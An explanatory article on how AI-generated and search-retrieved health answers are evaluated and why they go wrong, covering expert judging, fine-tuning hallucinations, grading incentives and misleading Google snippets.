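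Readers can't report errors they don't notice. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that fluent, confident prose gives users no signal that anything is wrong. They describe a 60-year-old man who replaced table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT about removing chloride from his diet. He was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they never learned exactly what the chatbot had told him. The article is an argument rather than an experiment, and one case can't show how common such harm is, but it does illustrate why user satisfaction is poor evidence that a system is accurate.

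### What changes when experts do the judging?

Two comparisons from 2023 used health professionals as judges. In one, published in JAMA Internal Medicine, Ayers and colleagues compared ChatGPT's answers to 195 questions from a Reddit forum with the answers physicians had posted there. The evaluators preferred ChatGPT's answer in 79% of 585 evaluations. But ChatGPT's answers averaged 211 words and the physicians' 52, so the evaluators were also choosing between a full reply and a quick one. Shekar and colleagues criticized the study for leaving out the public's view.

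The other comparison tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google. Physicians compared its answers to 1,066 consumer questions with answers by other physicians, voting separately on nine aspects, including agreement with scientific consensus, missing information and possible harm. They preferred the model on every aspect except inaccurate or irrelevant content, an exception that a single overall vote would have hidden. Both models are now long out of date, so these comparisons are mainly of interest for their methods.

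Tran, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MedReadCtrl*, used both votes and ratings, so the two can be compared. They fine-tuned a small model, Llama 3 8B, to rewrite text for a given US school grade and tested it against GPT-4 on 30 medical texts. Two medical experts saw the outputs in random order and chose the one that better met the requested reading level and had higher quality. They preferred the fine-tuned model in 71.7% of cases and GPT-4 in 23.3%, and their agreement was high (kappa 0.807).

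The experts' ratings of the same systems are much closer than the votes. The fine-tuned model averaged 4.61 out of five for accuracy and 4.52 for clarity, while GPT-4 averaged 4.33 and 3.87. A system can win by three to one because it is slightly better most of the time, and the loser may still be quite good. The ratings also suggest that reading level influenced the votes more than accuracy did. When GPT-4 explained medical jargon for second-graders, it scored 4.10 for accuracy but only 2.60 for clarity, so these experts, unlike CHARD's workers, were evidently judging the two qualities separately.

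The experts' high agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because both were co-authors of the paper and followed the same detailed guidelines. The sample was also small, at thirty texts, and no patients took part. Other language models used as judges preferred the fine-tuned model less often than the experts did, only 60.0% of the time. Tran and colleagues had these models compare each pair in both orders, because language models often favor an answer for its position.

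Heineking and colleagues used rankings instead of votes. For each of 20 consumer health questions, a doctor ranked a web page and answers from four language models. Ranking five texts gives ten pairwise comparisons, which saves the expert a lot of time. The doctor almost always put ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) first and Llama-2 13B second, ahead of the web page. This reverses CHARD's accuracy result, but the doctor had to combine relevance, readability and credibility in one ranking. A page could have ranked lower because it was tedious to read, not because it was wrong. The doctor was the only judge and also a co-author.

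### From preferences to errors

Even a perfect judge's win rate may not reveal how often a system is wrong. Suppose a judge always picks the correct text when only one of the two is correct, and otherwise declares a tie. Let $a$ be the share of retrieved texts that contain an error and $b$ the share of generated texts that do. The retrieved text wins when only the generated one is wrong, and loses when only the retrieved one is wrong. Pairs in which both are wrong count toward $a$ and $b$ equally, so they cancel out:

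$$\text{wins}-\text{losses} = b-a$$

Even if judges picked a winner only when exactly one text was correct, pairwise results might not show how often either text was wrong. Say the retrieved text wins 30% of the pairs, loses 10% and ties the other 60%. If both texts were correct in every tie, then 10% of the retrieved texts and 30% of the generated ones were wrong. If both were wrong in every tie, the figures are 70% and 90%. Real judges also pick winners when both texts are correct or both are wrong. CHARD's workers named a winner on accuracy in nearly every vote, so the retrieved text's 48-point lead over T5-large doesn't even show the gap between the two error rates.

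Measuring how often a system is wrong requires checking each text separately. *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026) reports such a check on doctors' replies that a language model, Llama-3.1, had edited to sound more empathetic. Two urologists from the Mayo Clinic reviewed 163 edited replies and flagged 32, about one in five, for possible fabrications or clinical inaccuracies. People choosing between the original and edited replies could have preferred the edited ones for their warmth, and their votes would not have revealed these possible errors.

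A count of errors still treats a misspelled drug name and a dangerous dose alike, but the review form in *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) separates minor errors from serious ones. Reviewers read part of a chatbot's response, along with earlier reviewers' comments on it, and choose one of four options: it contains incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding, its errors are too minor to matter, it contains no incorrect information, or they can't judge it without more research. CHARD's workers did not have the last option.

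The severity of errors matters even for a system that wins its comparisons. Tran and colleagues found that their preferred model had turned "increasing chest pain episodes" into "he gets hurt in his chest a lot". The rewritten sentence is easy to read, but it describes an injury instead of what may be a heart problem. In a win rate, the model would lose at most one vote per judge for this error, the same as for an awkward phrase.

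Rubric grading can give such an error more weight. The best-known example is HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, which covers thousands of medical conversations. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) explains that each HealthBench rubric lists criteria worth positive or negative points, and a grader marks whether the response meets each one. For a question about acromegaly, an invented rubric might give 7 points for naming excess growth hormone as the cause, give 5 for mentioning that medicines can treat it, and take away 8 for calling the tumor harmless. An answer that did all three would get 4 of 12 possible points.

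Rubric grading produces a score that doesn't depend on an opponent, and anyone can look up which criteria an answer failed. Afolabi and colleagues cite HealthBench among the benchmarks that put accuracy first, and argue that accuracy alone misses other risks, such as the unclear origin of information. A rubric also covers only the errors its writers anticipate. If nobody wrote a criterion against calling the tumor harmless, the same answer would get full marks.

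## How does a fine-tuned model come to name the wrong drug or cause?

CHARD's best model, T5-large, listed the wrong drugs when asked to explain why medication treats hyperhidrosis (excessive sweating). It gave ibuprofen, a painkiller, and phenytoin and phenobarbital, which are epilepsy drugs. The crowdworker named glycopyrrolate and three other anticholinergics, which block the nerve signals that trigger sweating.

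The template for ankylosing spondylitis, an inflammatory disease of the spine, required an explanation of why age is a risk factor. T5-large generated "people over 50 years of age are at a higher risk", and the other three fine-tuned models also generated explanations in which the risk rises with age. But about 80% of people with the disease have their first symptoms before age 30.

Feng and colleagues did not trace either error to its cause, so any explanation is partly guesswork. But researchers have since run controlled experiments on why fine-tuned models produce false statements, and the results make some explanations much more likely than others.

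### Why training rewards a plausible drug

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce a number called the loss. For one training example, the loss is

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

where $x$ is the unfinished template and $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the crowdworker's text. A token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one to which it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. Nothing in the formula concerns medicine. If the crowdworker's next word is "glycopyrrolate", the loss is the same whether the model put the rest of its probability on "ibuprofen" or on a harmless alternative such as "prescription".

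T5-large also learned from its training examples to always give a reason after "because". The workers had to supply a reason for every template, so the examples included no refusals.

After the words "medications such as", nearly every sensible continuation is a drug name. The right drug depends on the disease, but if the model links hyperhidrosis only weakly to glycopyrrolate, it will give more of the probability to drugs that are common in general. Ibuprofen is common everywhere, including in CHARD's training set. Feng and colleagues noted that the other two drugs, phenytoin and phenobarbital, were not in that set, so T5-large had probably picked them up in pretraining. Medical texts often list these two together, so once the model had produced one, the other was likely to follow. This account is an inference, but it fits what we know about where the names came from.

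The method of choosing the output also matters. Feng and colleagues used beam search, which kept the five most probable partial sentences at each step and returned the most probable complete one. The chosen sentence only has to be more probable than the other candidates, so its own probability may be tiny. A patient can't tell from the sentence whether the model gave it a probability near 100% or rated a hundred alternatives almost as probable.

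The ankylosing spondylitis error seems to come from a different shortcut. Risk rises with age for many conditions, including Alzheimer's and Parkinson's, both of which are in CHARD. A model that has learned this pattern but not the facts about a particular disease is likely to be right when it writes "older people are at higher risk". T5-base and BART-large also replaced the disease's name with "ankylosis", which means the stiffening or fusion of a joint.

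Experimental evidence supports the idea that models learn general patterns before individual facts. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained small models on invented biographies, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. The models quickly learned how common each birthplace or employer was overall. They then stopped improving for a while, and this plateau lasted longer when the data included more people. They learned which facts belonged to which person only after the plateau. Similarly, a model that had learned how common each typical age of onset is across diseases, but not which age belongs to which disease, would produce something very like CHARD's answers on ankylosing spondylitis.

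### Did back-translation teach the models false facts?

Some of CHARD's training text was false. The software back-translated only the explanation, not the start of the sentence, so the output was still attached to the original disease. As a result, a garbled sentence about a hospital in Vancouver was given as the reason why stress management helps prevent multiple sclerosis. The loss is computed the same way for an example like this as for a correct one.

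Half of the training examples for both BART models were paraphrases generated at this highest temperature, one for each explanation. Feng and colleagues thought that some noise might make the models more robust. That may be true of noise in grammar and word choice, but it is risky to assume the same of noise in medical facts.

Even so, back-translation probably didn't cause either of the errors above. All four models got ankylosing spondylitis wrong, even though T5-large trained on much milder paraphrases than BART did. The published samples at temperatures just above and below T5-large's setting are mostly sound, apart from slips such as "you block acne pores". A faulty translation is also unlikely to have inserted two epilepsy drugs into an explanation of sweating.

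### Wrong answers resemble the unfamiliar training examples

During fine-tuning, a model will meet some questions that it has no way of answering from its pretraining. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it learns a "blind guess" for them. This is a single set of probabilities that ignores the question and fits the answers to all the unfamiliar examples as well as possible:

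$$P_{\text{guess}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{unfamiliar}} \text{loss}(P, \text{answer}_i)$$

Suppose a model trains on ten questions about drugs for conditions that its earlier training didn't cover. The answer is ibuprofen in four cases and a different drug in each of the other six. With nothing to tell the questions apart, the model minimizes its average loss by giving ibuprofen a probability of 0.4 and each of the others 0.1. The loss is then 1.75, compared with 1.95 if all seven drugs were treated as equally likely. If the software then picks the most probable answer, the model will answer "ibuprofen" to every unfamiliar question about drugs. It can't learn to answer "I don't know", because that phrase never appears in the training answers and giving it any probability would increase the loss.

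Kang and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 7B with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard exam for language models. They fine-tuned one model on data in which the answers A, B, C and D were equally common. For a second model, they changed only the unfamiliar questions, so that half of those had the answer B and half had C. Both models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model drifted towards an even spread over the four letters and the second towards an even split between B and C. The unfamiliar examples must have caused this difference, because the training was otherwise the same.

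They also used trivia questions to test whether a model can learn to decline to answer. When they replaced the answers to unfamiliar training questions with "I don't know", the model increasingly gave that reply to unfamiliar test questions. When they replaced the same number of answers at random, the model declined about as often on easy questions as on hard ones. A developer therefore has to know which facts a model lacks before training it to answer "I don't know".

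The same thing happened with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and receives a score for each. A correct answer scored 2 points and a wrong one scored −3. When a refusal also scored −3, the models guessed at random on unfamiliar questions, since a guess could do no worse. When a refusal scored 0, they mostly refused. Under that scoring, answering beats refusing on average only if the probability $p$ of being right is above 60%, because $2p - 3(1-p)$ must be positive.

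For CHARD, the blind guess could explain why T5-large listed drugs so readily and why ibuprofen was among them. It doesn't explain why the model named phenytoin and phenobarbital, which it could not have copied from the original training answers. Kang and colleagues measured single letters and short answers from a different kind of model, so applying their result to whole explanations from T5 requires some extrapolation.

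### What happens when a model learns new facts in fine-tuning?

Blind guesses occur on questions the model couldn't answer before fine-tuning, but fine-tuning can also make a model fail on questions it used to get right. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, measured this in PaLM 2, a Google model, using short factual questions.

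They first tested which facts the model could already recall by giving it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt. For each set, they recorded the model's top answer and 16 further answers generated with some randomness. They then used the results to sort the facts into four categories.

| Category | Test | Example from the study |
|---|---|---|
| Highly known | The top answer is always correct | Who founded Science of Mind? |
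| Maybe known | The top answer is sometimes correct | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only the randomized answers are ever correct | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | No answer is ever correct | Where is Benedict located? |

The researchers then fine-tuned the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on questions that were not in the training data. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When it did learn them, its accuracy on the test questions fell. A simple regression fits the results well ($R^2 = 0.86$):

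$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{N} - 8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training examples, and $N_{\text{known}}$ and $N_{\text{unknown}}$ count only the examples that the model has learned to answer correctly.

For a training set that is half known and half unknown, the predicted accuracy is $36.9 + 3.65$, or about 40.6%, when the model has learned all of the known half and none of the unknown half. The prediction falls to 36.4% if the model goes on to learn the unknown half too. Measured accuracy was a little higher, at 43.0% at its best point and 38.8% after 50 epochs (passes through the training data), but it dropped by almost exactly the predicted amount.

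Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that were not in the training data. The coefficients for these questions were smaller but had the same signs, 3.2 for known facts and −3.0 for unknown ones. So learning where an obscure town is can make a model worse at naming the founder of an organization. In the most extreme case, a model trained for 50 epochs on unknown facts alone was 55.8% accurate on highly known facts, compared with 95.6% when training stopped early.

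Stopping early prevented most of the harm. Accuracy peaked after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. Removing the unknown facts from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy at that point, but a large difference after 50 epochs.

Replacing the unknown answers with "I don't know" also worked. The model then answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, so it answered only 36% of all the questions correctly, down from 43%. But wrong answers fell from 57% of all questions to 22%, which is surely better for patients overall.

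Gekhman and colleagues tested a single model on one-phrase answers, and they acknowledge that their results may not carry over to longer text. For CHARD, Feng and colleagues trained their large models for only 10 to 15 epochs and chose the best version by its ROUGE-2 score on the validation set, a form of early stopping. They also used a learning rate for T5-large one-hundredth of that for T5-base. If Gekhman and colleagues' results do apply here, T5-large may have learned few new facts from the crowdworkers and lost few old ones. But a model's ROUGE-2 score could keep rising while its factual accuracy fell.

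### Why do new facts damage old ones?

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that a model trained on unknown facts learns a general habit of answering without knowledge. More recent experiments point to a more specific cause. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the basic result with small Qwen models. Accuracy on facts the model had known well peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as the model learned new ones. It stayed above 95% when the training set contained only known facts, so fine-tuning alone did not cause the drop.

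The researchers then taught the model invented facts about which country a place is in. Some of the places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena", a blend of Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes for names. A million facts about realistic names cut accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million facts about codes cut it by 4 points at most. If the model had picked up a habit of guessing, both kinds should have lowered accuracy equally, since it knew nothing about either. The drops should also have been equal if the model had run out of room to store facts, since the number of facts was the same.

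They also made names that were partly realistic and partly code. With 10,000 facts of each type, the losses were 2.1 points for pure codes, 3.8 and 7.2 for the two mixtures, and 10.3 for fully realistic names. Kaplan and colleagues favor interference as the explanation. A model represents similar names in similar ways, so an adjustment that links Bergadena to Greece also links Milan slightly to Greece.

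This could matter in medicine, where names overlap by design. Many related drugs share an ending, such as "-statin" or "-pril", and many diseases share a root. But Kaplan and colleagues didn't test drugs or diseases, and CHARD's training set was a tiny fraction the size of theirs.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, measured attention, which is roughly how much a model draws on each earlier word when it produces the next one. After training on new facts about invented people, models drew less on the person's name in a question and more on the surrounding words. The effect was worst when every fact of a given type, such as each person's university, was new to the model. Even a small amount of such data did more harm than a mixture of known and new facts. When the researchers replaced all the facts of one type with new ones,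 accuracy on that type fell by more than half.

In CHARD's error on ankylosing spondylitis, the model seems to have ignored the disease's name. Without the name, the prompt is roughly "a person has an age risk factor because", and the obvious completion is that risk rises with age. Dang and colleagues also found that the damage spreads most easily between questions with similar wording, and CHARD's questions all came from one template. The dataset may have made the problem worse by writing some names as a single word, such as "AnkylosingSpondylitis", which is harder to match with the normal spelling in the pretraining text. But nobody has measured attention in CHARD's models.

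The researchers disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Zucchet and colleagues found that attention stayed remarkably stable when they fine-tuned models on facts about new people. They blame the feed-forward layers, which appear to store most facts. Kaplan and colleagues' results fit that view better. When they adjusted only the feed-forward layers, the model learned the new facts and lost as many old ones as usual. It kept its old facts when they adjusted only the attention layers, but learned almost no new ones. The weaker attention in Dang and colleagues' study could result from damage elsewhere.

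There are several ways to limit the harm, at least in small models:

- Dang and colleagues added a small number of known facts near the end of training, which restored attention to the names and substantially reduced errors.
- Kaplan and colleagues penalized the model whenever its predictions moved too far from those of an earlier copy of itself. This cut the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned the new ones.
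- The same penalty worked on a more ordinary set of 15,000 instructions and replies. Accuracy on known facts fell 1.7 points from its peak, compared with 7.4 in normal fine-tuning.

### Facts that appear only once

A model can also be wrong because pretraining never gave it enough evidence. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved a lower bound on such errors for arbitrary facts like a person's birthday, which can't be predicted from other people's birthdays.

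If a fifth of the facts in a large sample appear only once, then about a fifth of the next facts drawn from the same source will be new, according to an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. A calibrated model, meaning one whose probabilities match real frequencies, will therefore give about a fifth of its probability to statements it has never seen. But it can't tell a birthday it hasn't seen from the 364 wrong dates, so almost all of that probability goes to false statements.

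Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that receive questions and are able to answer "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

$$\text{error rate} \ge s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $s$ is the share of the training examples whose question appears exactly once with an answer, $E$ is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, $N$ is the number of training examples, and $\delta$ measures how far the model is from calibrated.

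Suppose the training data contain 100 million examples about birthdays, a fifth of which appear once, and the model is perfectly calibrated. Then the error rate is at least

$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{10^4} \approx 0.20 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18$$

So even with no mistakes in its training data, the model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong.

The limit applies to models straight after pretraining. Further training can reduce errors by making a model less calibrated, for example by teaching it to decline to answer some questions. Kalai and colleagues point out that it is easy to build a system that never hallucinates by having it answer from a database of questions and answers and output "I don't know" for everything else. A retrieval system with a curated source is similar, but it can still match a patient's question to the wrong entry.

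### Does the limit explain the hyperhidrosis error?

These errors probably don't occur because the facts are rare in the training data. Anticholinergics are a well-known treatment for excessive sweating, and large collections of web text must mention the link many times. The age at which ankylosing spondylitis begins is also standard information on health websites. Kalai and Vempala state that their result gives no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear more than once in the training data.

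We can't use the formula to learn anything about CHARD's fine-tuning data either. With T5-large's roughly 1,310 examples, the third term is about 2.2. Subtracting that from a share that can't exceed 1 gives a negative number, so the formula allows an error rate of zero.

That leaves two main possibilities. T5-large may never have stored the link, or it may have stored it but failed to retrieve it. Limited capacity could explain the first. Kalai and Vempala mention it as a separate cause of hallucination, and a model this small has to store its medical knowledge alongside everything else. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, built a test that distinguishes the two failures. They found that the best models had stored nearly all of the facts in the test but still often failed to recall them. Letting a model reason before it answered recovered a substantial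 share of the facts it had failed to recall.

T5-large had no such chance, since it had to continue directly from the word "because". But it is much smaller than the models in that study, so missing knowledge is more likely to explain its errors than theirs.

Feng and colleagues could have narrowed down the cause by testing T5-large before fine-tuning. If the original model could fill in "glycopyrrolate" for a blank in a sentence about drugs for sweating, then fine-tuning or the template was at fault. If it failed every time, over many attempts with different wording, it probably lacked the fact. Without that test, the most reasonable guess is that T5-large had at best a weak association between the disease and its drugs, and that the template and training made it likely to fill the gap with something plausible.

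### How grading rewards a guess

Developers have known about hallucination for years and have many ways to reduce it, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it persists because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model gives glycopyrrolate a 30% chance of being the right drug. Naming it earns 0.3 points on average and declining to answer earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical one that says "I don't know" when uncertain. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the researchers examined graded answers this way, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

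CHARD's evaluation had the same bias. A refusal would have shared no two-word sequences with the crowdworker's explanation of how drugs treat hyperhidrosis, while T5-large's false answer shared "such as". Replacing ibuprofen with glycopyrrolate in that answer would have added only one more match. The human judges would probably also have marked a refusal down as uninformative.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) accompanies its argument with an experiment on much stronger models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered 4,326 factual questions twice and refused to answer when its two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer correct ones, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a change that made the models more trustworthy.

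The experiment shows that accuracy scores can discourage a useful fix, but not how much of the hallucination in current models comes from this pressure rather than from missing facts or failures of recall. Developers also use other measures, and some accept lower accuracy in exchange for fewer errors. On the same set of questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and was wrong more than three-quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini declined to answer far more often and made many fewer errors, but had slightly lower accuracy.

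Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. To encourage a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold $t$, a test can give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a refusal, and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so the model with a 30% chance of naming the right drug would lose 1.8 points on average by guessing. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake could do. For a question about which drug to take, 90% seems like a sensible minimum, which would make the penalty 9 points.

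## How can a copied passage mislead a patient?

A system that only copies can't invent a drug for excessive sweating, as T5-large did, but it still has to choose a page, choose a passage from it and decide where to stop. A bad choice at any of these steps can mislead a patient even though every word comes from the source.

Feng and colleagues printed ten of CHARD's 141 retrieved texts, and six of the ten have at least one of the faults in this table. They chose the ten to illustrate their discussion, so six in ten is not an error rate for all 141. The table shows each search paraphrased as a question.

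| Fault | What the search was about | What Google returned |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong topic | Why does fixing poor posture help prevent costochondritis? | A list of painkillers |
| Reversed relation | Why is infection a risk factor for excessive sweating? | Text on how excessive sweating leads to skin infections |
| Lost context | Why is diet a risk factor for rheumatoid arthritis? | The results of "this study", without naming the study |
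| Truncation | Why is a life-changing event a risk factor for depression? | The search listing of a journal article, cut off mid-sentence |
| Outdated text (possibly) | The same question about depression | The same article, which dates from 2007 |
| Unsuitable reading level | Why are other medical conditions a risk factor for depression? | A list that includes "somatization" and "hyperlipidemia" |

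### Passages that answer a different question

The costochondritis passage matched the disease but nothing else in the search. It opened with a question about how to relieve the condition, then discussed acetaminophen, ibuprofen and naproxen. Feng and colleagues called it difficult to read and noted that it covered treatment instead of prevention. A patient who had asked about posture would probably notice the mismatch and search again.

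A reversed relation is harder to notice because the passage contains all the right words. One search was about infections that cause sweating, and the crowdworker's answer named tuberculosis and HIV. According to the text Google returned, however, people with hyperhidrosis have a nearly 30% greater risk of skin infections than healthy people. Someone with unexplained sweating could read this and learn about athlete's foot without learning that a serious infection might be the cause. A system that matches words scores a passage containing "infection" and "hyperhidrosis" the same whichever causes the other. Generated text can also have this fault. T5-large got the direction right in this case, but BART-base reversed it as Google had.

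A passage can also seem to answer yes to a question that its authors never considered. Gizmodo reported that a search for "can I remove a tick with my teeth?" brought up advice from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, meant for people using tweezers, to pull upward with steady, even pressure.

### Sentences that depend on the rest of the page

A sentence often makes sense only with the one before it. In the arthritis example, "this study" linked a high intake of carbohydrates to the disease. Without the rest of the article, a patient can't tell how many people took part or whether other researchers found the same link.

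Losing a heading can be much more dangerous. *Risks of using "generative AI" for information access* (Bender, 2024) reproduces screenshots that a Twitter user took in October 2021 of a University of Utah health page and the Google result drawn from it. The page listed things not to do when someone has a seizure, such as holding the person down or putting something in their mouth. Google showed the list without the "do not", so it looked like first-aid advice. *What to know about epilepsy and providing first aid during a seizure* (Medical Xpress, 2023), an article provided by the University of Kentucky, warns that an object in the mouth can lead to a bite injury or choking, and that restraint can injure either person. The hospital's page was correct and the error arose when Google extracted the list, so Bender considers this more than a case of "garbage in, garbage out".

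Google's *Featured snippets and your website* describes an HTML attribute, data-nosnippet, that keeps marked text out of snippets. A hospital could apply it to lists of things to avoid. It would be simpler to start every item with "do not", so that each one is safe to copy alone.

Pages that correct a myth have a similar weakness because they usually have to state the myth first. Full Fact's *Google search is vandalising the internet* describes how slightly different searches made Google copy different parts of one of the fact-checking organization's own articles, about the size of the crowd at a London rally. The results ranged from correct to "actively misleading". Many health pages also have this structure. The Medical Xpress article, for example, mentions the myth that people can swallow their tongues during a seizure, and a poorly chosen extract could include the myth without the correction.

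### Opposite answers from the same article

Sarah Presch, a director at the marketing software company Dragon Metrics, investigated how the wording of a search changes the snippet. Her best medical example, in Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Snippets Show Contradictory Information, Study Finds*, involves two snippets from the same Mayo Clinic article. A search for "link between coffee and hypertension" produced one about caffeine causing spikes in blood pressure, while a search for "no link between coffee and hypertension" produced one about caffeine having no long-term effect. Presch also discussed contradictory results on Candour's podcast episode *Confirmation bias in search* (2024), where she appears as Sarah Pokorná.

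Both statements can be true, since caffeine could raise blood pressure for a few hours and have no lasting effect. A patient with high blood pressure needs to know both, but each searcher got only the one that matched their query, which may well be what they already believed. Hu and colleagues warn of the same danger in searches about pregnancy, where mistaking "safe" for "unsafe" could have severe consequences.

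Google's spokesperson replied that users can scroll down to find other viewpoints and that the "About this result" feature helps them evaluate sources. That is true, but it doesn't help much if people stop at the first answer, which is especially likely when they are in a hurry. Presch's examples show that the problem exists, but a handful of chosen searches can't show how common it is.

### What gets cut

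CHARD's truncated texts stop mid-sentence, so a patient can see that something is missing. A passage cut off at the end of a sentence would give no such warning. The CHARD text on life-changing events gives an article's title, author, year and citation count, begins a list of risk factors for recurrent depression, and stops at "lifetime number of". Another, on grief, ends with "Sadness and grief are".

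The best measurement of this problem comes from first aid. For *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, Birkun and Gautam (2023) ran ten searches on what to do about bleeding, chest pain, choking, a seizure or someone who isn't breathing. They collected each featured snippet along with up to ten answers from "People also ask", a section where Google lists related questions and answers them with copied text. Of the 98 items collected, they excluded 66, mostly because they didn't address the original search, and removed duplicates, which left 27. They compared these answers, and the web pages Google copied them from, with the Red Cross's 2020 first-aid guidelines.

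Of the 27 source pages, 22 told readers to call a particular emergency number, but only three of the copied answers told them to call for help. No copied answer about choking advised starting CPR if the person became unresponsive. For each emergency, the researchers averaged the share of texts that gave each recommended instruction in full. These averages ranged from 0% to 19.5% for the copied answers and from 16.7% to 47.6% for the source pages. The researchers suggest that Google's software picks the one quotation that most resembles the search and can't assemble the important steps from the whole page.

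The 66 exclusions are weak evidence about featured snippets. The researchers collected at most one snippet per search, so at least 88 of the 98 items came from "People also ask". Low scores were inevitable, because a few sentences could never cover a full first-aid checklist. But advice to call for help takes only a few words, and its absence from 24 of the 27 answers is hard to excuse. Eighteen answers also included advice that contradicted the guidelines or was unsuitable for untrained people, such as baking soda for chest pain or a tourniquet for bleeding.

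### Old and difficult text

The 2007 article on depression was about 15 years old when Feng and colleagues retrieved it. It may still be accurate, since the risk factors for depression may not have changed much, but advice on feeding peanuts to infants was nearly reversed in a similar period. Readers need a date to judge whether a passage might be out of date, and the depression article was the only one of the ten printed texts with a date. Shah and Bender (2024), in *Envisioning Information Access Systems*, list the display of documents' creation and update dates among the open research questions for search systems.

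The text on depression and other medical conditions was copied from writing for specialists. It used the term "hyperlipidemia", while T5-large used "high cholesterol", which means nearly the same thing and is much easier to understand. The copied sentence also listed the connections that researchers had studied most often, but not what they had found. A patient with asthma would learn that researchers had studied asthma and depression, but not whether one makes the other more likely.

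### When the copied text corrects the patient

Copying worked well in the thyroid cancer example. Google's text explained that chemotherapy seldom helps, but also that doctors often combine it with radiation for anaplastic thyroid cancer and sometimes use it for other advanced cancers that no longer respond to other treatments.

Nothing in the other five texts, including T5-large's, casts doubt on the template's assumption that chemotherapy is a treatment for the disease. T5-base and BART-base generated text saying that chemotherapy reduces the risk of thyroid cancer, as if it were preventive. Even the crowdworker's general account of how chemotherapy works, though accurate, could leave most patients expecting a treatment they won't need.

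Google's text was better because the original page's writer knew that patients would wonder about chemotherapy and had answered them. The search software had not necessarily detected a doubtful premise. In *'Data Void': Google Search To Stop Giving Answers To Silly Questions*, Hern (2022) reported that when no such page existed, a search for when Snoopy assassinated Abraham Lincoln produced the answer "1865". Google said it had trained its systems to detect false premises better and had cut the number of snippets shown in such cases by 40%. Showing no answer is clearly right for the Snoopy search, but if a system had withheld its answer about thyroid cancer because the question's premise was doubtful, the patient would not have seen the correction.

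### What does a curated source fix?

Curation mainly improves the quality of the text and keeps it up to date. In Birkun and Gautam's study, the answers came most often from commercial websites, and some of the source pages left out life-saving steps or gave harmful advice. Librarians or doctors could reject those pages, record the date of each remaining page's last review, and remove pages that are overdue for review.

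Curating the sources would not have prevented the errors about ticks, seizures and coffee. Those passages came from the CDC, a university hospital and the Mayo Clinic, all of which a medical librarian would probably accept. CHiQA itself indexes the Mayo Clinic's pages.

Matching a question to the right passage is difficult even in a curated collection. Ben Abacha and Demner-Fushman's 2019 system searched trusted sources, but its first answer was right for only a quarter of real consumer questions. Modern retrieval should do better.

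Software that has found the right page still has to find the right sentences. Savery and colleagues gave their experts passages that averaged 631 tokens, and the experts' copied summaries kept about a fifth of that. The researchers then tested simple methods for extracting three sentences from the full web pages, and used ROUGE-2 to measure the overlap with the experts' selections.

| Method | Overlap with the experts' extracts |
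|---|---|
| First three sentences | 0.11 |
| Three random sentences | 0.08 |
| Three sentences most similar to the question | 0.08 |

Two experts' extracts overlapped by 0.82. Comparing the software with the experts is a little unfair, because the software had to search whole pages and could select only three sentences, while the experts' extracts averaged seven. But choosing the sentences most like the question did no better than random selection under the same constraints. This makes sense, because a sentence that repeats the question's words often introduces the subject without answering the question.

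Curating a collection can leave more gaps in its coverage, because it makes the collection smaller. *HandsOnAid* (2026) describes an offline first-aid assistant whose developers identified seven topics that their collection covered poorly, including infant choking, opioid overdose and burn cooling. The assistant normally retrieves a question and answer to help a language model respond, but it skips retrieval for these topics. This avoids giving the model a related but wrong passage, such as adult choking instructions for a baby, but it only works for gaps that the developers know about.

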